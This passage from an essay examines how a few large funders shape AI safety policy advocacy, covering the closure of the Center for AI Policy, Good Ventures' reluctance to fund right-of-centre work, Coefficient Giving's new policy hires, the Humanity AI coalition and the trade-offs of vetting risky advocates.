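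Green-Lowe suspected that funders had given too much weight to Larsen's departure in the spring of 2024. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than expected, thought CAIP too weak to succeed before someone built superintelligence, and preferred research and writing. A founder's loss of confidence is evidence about a group, but Larsen's doubts about political change would apply to almost any small lobbying organisation.

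Confidentiality explains why funders didn't publish their criticisms, but not why they told CAIP so little in private. Green-Lowe said he would probably have accepted their judgment if someone had told him whom he had offended or which proposals were unrealistic. He reports that one fund manager, who had worked at CAIP until early 2024, repeatedly offered to write down his objections but never did. A detailed criticism can reveal who made it, but a funder can explain why a bill is unrealistic without exposing anyone. Both sides of the older dispute would support giving such reasons, because strategic funders value clear goals and trust-based funders are supposed to deliver bad news early.

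Most of this evidence comes from Green-Lowe, who lost his organisation, but he reproduced the main rejection emails and sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders so they could correct errors. The case is strong evidence that a handful of funders can close an advocacy group, but it does little to show that they were wrong to close this one.

### Right-of-centre advocacy

By late 2024, Republicans were about to control the White House and both houses of Congress, and AI safety groups needed allies among them. Around that time, in an online discussion, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He called the boundaries fuzzy and denied a rumour that Good Ventures avoided anything even slightly right of centre. Open Philanthropy recommended such work to other donors. He said millions of dollars,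 perhaps tens of millions, were available for it, and good proposals were much scarcer than money.

Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs one of the field's main discussion sites, thought this understated the problem. He estimated that about 95 percent of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced still came from Good Ventures, so other donors could not make up for its reluctance. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team. Habryka conceded that the share might be much lower in AI policy, so his figure is a poor guide to the money available for right-of-centre advocates.

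Habryka's point about incentives is more persuasive. A founder who hears that the field's largest donor is reluctant may never write a proposal, and the donor's advisers will then see few good ones. Habryka also suspected that Open Philanthropy's staff would gradually underrate grants that Good Ventures disliked, because they had to stay on good terms with it. But good proposals would also be scarce if few conservatives were interested in catastrophic risks from AI. To test which explanation was right, a donor would have to promise money publicly and see who applied. Muehlhauser did invite right-of-centre founders to apply, but in a comment thread that few of them were likely to read.

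Another participant made a more modest request, accepting that Good Ventures was entitled to decline whatever it liked but asking a funder of that size to say clearly which areas it would not support, so that other donors could fill the gap. That seems right, and it would do Good Ventures little harm beyond some criticism.

Muehlhauser confirmed the reluctance himself, so it is stronger evidence that a funder left work unfunded than the ratio of researchers to advocates is. How much advocacy the reluctance prevented is unknown.

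In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* that Watney would take over US AI policy from Muehlhauser, whose team now concentrates on international policy. Watney had worked at think tanks on the centre-left and the free-market right before he co-founded the nonpartisan Institute for Progress. In *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, an advertisement for his new team, Coefficient lists "durable cross-partisan coalitions" among its aims and seeks people who can build support that outlasts a change of government. Good Ventures could still decline particular grants, and neither document mentions its limits. But other donors now supply a larger share of the field's money than in 2024, so Good Ventures' reluctance probably matters less.

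### Choosing which groups should exist

The advertisement also describes the second way of directing advocacy, in which grantmakers "identify the organizations and ideas that need to exist" and find founders for them. Coefficient expects each new AI policy grantmaker to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, and sometimes much more, which makes CAIP's whole budget small by comparison.

For example, Coefficient was an early supporter of the Institute for Progress and has now hired the institute's co-founder, Watney, to decide which other policy groups to start. Watney knows what a new group needs from a funder and has a record that Coefficient admires. He may also find it easier to see promise in people who work the way he did.

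The appointment partly meets the requests of Green-Lowe, who had urged funders to hire people with political experience and to recruit from mainstream foundations. The advertisement doesn't ask for experience at such foundations. Watney and Green-Lowe also seem to disagree about what is missing. Watney wants philanthropy to ensure that there are "well-vetted ideas on the shelf and thoughtful people in the room". Green-Lowe thought the field already had enough ideas and needed people to take them to Congress.

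### Caution in advance

The evidence that advocates censor themselves to please funders is mostly opinion. The post that counts 3.6 researchers for each advocate also asserts that many organisations self-censor, and that funders treat repeating an argument as redundant. It reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover". But most of the submitting organisations probably never expected money from an AI safety funder, and many may not be worried about takeover.

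Habryka thought that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz could make a grant less likely. Muehlhauser posted a colleague's list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had publicly criticised leading AI companies. It mistakenly included two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. Even a correct list would not have shown whether Habryka was right, since a grantee can feel free to criticise OpenAI and still hesitate to criticise its own funder.

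Habryka's later experience is better evidence, and it counts against his fear. When he announced Lightcone Commons in 2026, Moskovitz was among its first backers. But Habryka was already well known, and an unknown founder could not be confident of the same support.

A funder can also encourage caution without meaning to. Muehlhauser wrote that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should argue their case "loudly and repeatedly", because lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He also wrote that most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips, had come from people who worked largely behind the scenes for years. Both may be true, but a group planning its next grant application might reasonably conclude that quiet work was safer to propose.

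CAIP faced a different kind of pressure, over its message. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that it was blurring the danger of human extinction with lesser problems, such as unreliable software, and would sacrifice honesty to gain influence. Green-Lowe denied this and defended also mentioning smaller risks to congressional staff. Wording that suits Congress may put off a funder. CAIP did not change its message, and this single case shows how such pressure arises but not how often groups give in to it.

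### Tallinn's list and Humanity AI

Jaan Tallinn is unusually open about what he wants SFF's money to achieve. His published priorities include certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, labelling rules, committees that could veto dangerous projects, and off-switches. He also lists more constructive aims, such as controls built into hardware and AI that helps people think.

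Because Tallinn's list is public, other people can dispute it. One critic called the veto committees unworkable until outside groups could put real pressure on AI companies, and suggested starting with a citizens' assembly instead. But the list doesn't tell applicants how well they have to perform. When SFF turned CAIP down, some of its recommenders wrote that other groups had done more to change policy, but didn't name the changes. The list therefore meets Green-Lowe's demand for explicit goals but not his demand for scoring.

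A group that dislikes all these funders might look to mainstream foundations. In October 2025, ten of them, including Ford, Mellon and Packard, started the Humanity AI coalition. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year programme covering democracy, education, culture, work and security. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025), the foundations wanted to reduce AI developers' influence over the technology.

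The coalition's funding averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026, and most of it is for purposes other than AI safety. The coalition's examples of security problems are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists nine groups that received $500,000 each. They include the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on labour, climate and government, and the Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists to report on AI.

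In September 2026 Humanity AI offered another $10 million for projects led by the people AI affects. Its director, Beth Goldberg, called the offer an invitation for communities to "set the agenda" (Humanity AI, 2026). Under Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), workers, artists, students or teachers should define a project's goals and lead the work. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million, can last three years and are paid upfront where feasible.

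Despite the language, the foundations had already made many of the decisions. They limited the call to education, work and culture, named three acceptable approaches, and excluded research-only projects. The lead applicant must be a charity, so a lobbying organisation like CAIP could not lead a proposal. Within those limits, applicants choose their own goals, with more freedom than Coefficient gives them. But the call offers little money for campaigning against catastrophic risks. Humanity AI makes AI philanthropy as a whole more varied but does little to reduce safety advocates' dependence on a few donors.

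### Which older arguments carry over

The case for trusting grantees is strongest when they know more than the funder and bear the consequences of their own mistakes. But an advocacy group's mistakes can also hurt other groups. If one group exaggerates a danger when talking to a senator's staff, the staff may stop listening to everyone who works on the same problem. A group can also win a law that makes things worse. Open Philanthropy gave the example of strict rules in the United States and Europe that push AI development towards countries with lower safety standards.

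Open Philanthropy calculated how a risk of harm lowers the expected value of a grant. If $1 million has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected benefit is 40 units. If it also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units.

Suppose next that careful vetting reduces the chance of harm to 5 percent, which raises the expected benefit to 35 units. But the boldest groups often look the riskiest, and vetting may exclude some of the best of them. If it also halves the chance of success, the expected benefit falls to 15, which is worse than with no vetting. The risk of harm to others is therefore a good reason to choose advocates carefully, but not to prefer the most cautious ones. It also gives a funder little reason to restrict a grant to one project, since a group with a project grant can offend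 a senator just as easily.

Coefficient's policy team also has its own knowledge. It works in Washington, and people who talk to congressional offices every week don't need to defer to a lobbyist as much as a grantmaker in California does.

Strategic philanthropy has a different weakness in this field, which is that progress is hard to monitor. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, note that environmental groups can measure carbon dioxide or water quality, while people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe must rely on indirect signs of success. Which signs count depends on a funder's theory of what reduces the risk. For example, a funder who wants a pause would see a law that delays new AI models as a success, while one who thinks responsible companies need to stay ahead might see it as a setback.

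Funders can still test smaller predictions, and Longview says it attaches numerical ones to the grants it recommends. Sharing these with grantees would give them much of what Green-Lowe wanted without a full scorecard. Funders would learn even more by also recording predictions for groups they reject, because otherwise they can discover mistakes only in the grants they made.

Short timelines make some of the older advice hard to follow. American health reformers had about sixteen years to recover from defeat. Coefficient Giving has a team planning for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, although it thinks most of its work would be worthwhile on longer timelines too. If time is short, a three-year grant might cover most of the period that matters. It would spare a good group from constant fundraising but leave little chance to move the money if the group turned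 out to be weak. Closing a group also does more harm, because its successor must spend months rebuilding contacts in Congress. Green-Lowe asked funders who lacked the staff to review a grantee in time to keep funding it at its current level. That request is more reasonable when a new group can't easily replace the old one.

The argument from power doesn't depend on timelines or feedback. Decisions about AI will affect people who have never heard of Good Ventures or SFF, and the urgency of the danger doesn't give those people more say over safety advocacy. The worry about movement capture applies too. But most grantees already shared these funders' concern about catastrophic risk, so the funders influence the movement's choice of remedies more than its purpose.

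Funders have a reason to coordinate advocates when one group can damage the others. But in the cap-and-trade campaign, funders coordinated so closely that they had few alternatives when their one coalition failed. Advocacy groups could instead tell one another which offices they are meeting and what they plan to ask for, while several funders with different views decide separately whom to support. This would prevent some of the harm without committing everyone to the same strategy. It would work only if the funders judged groups independently, and some of those that turned down CAIP apparently did not.
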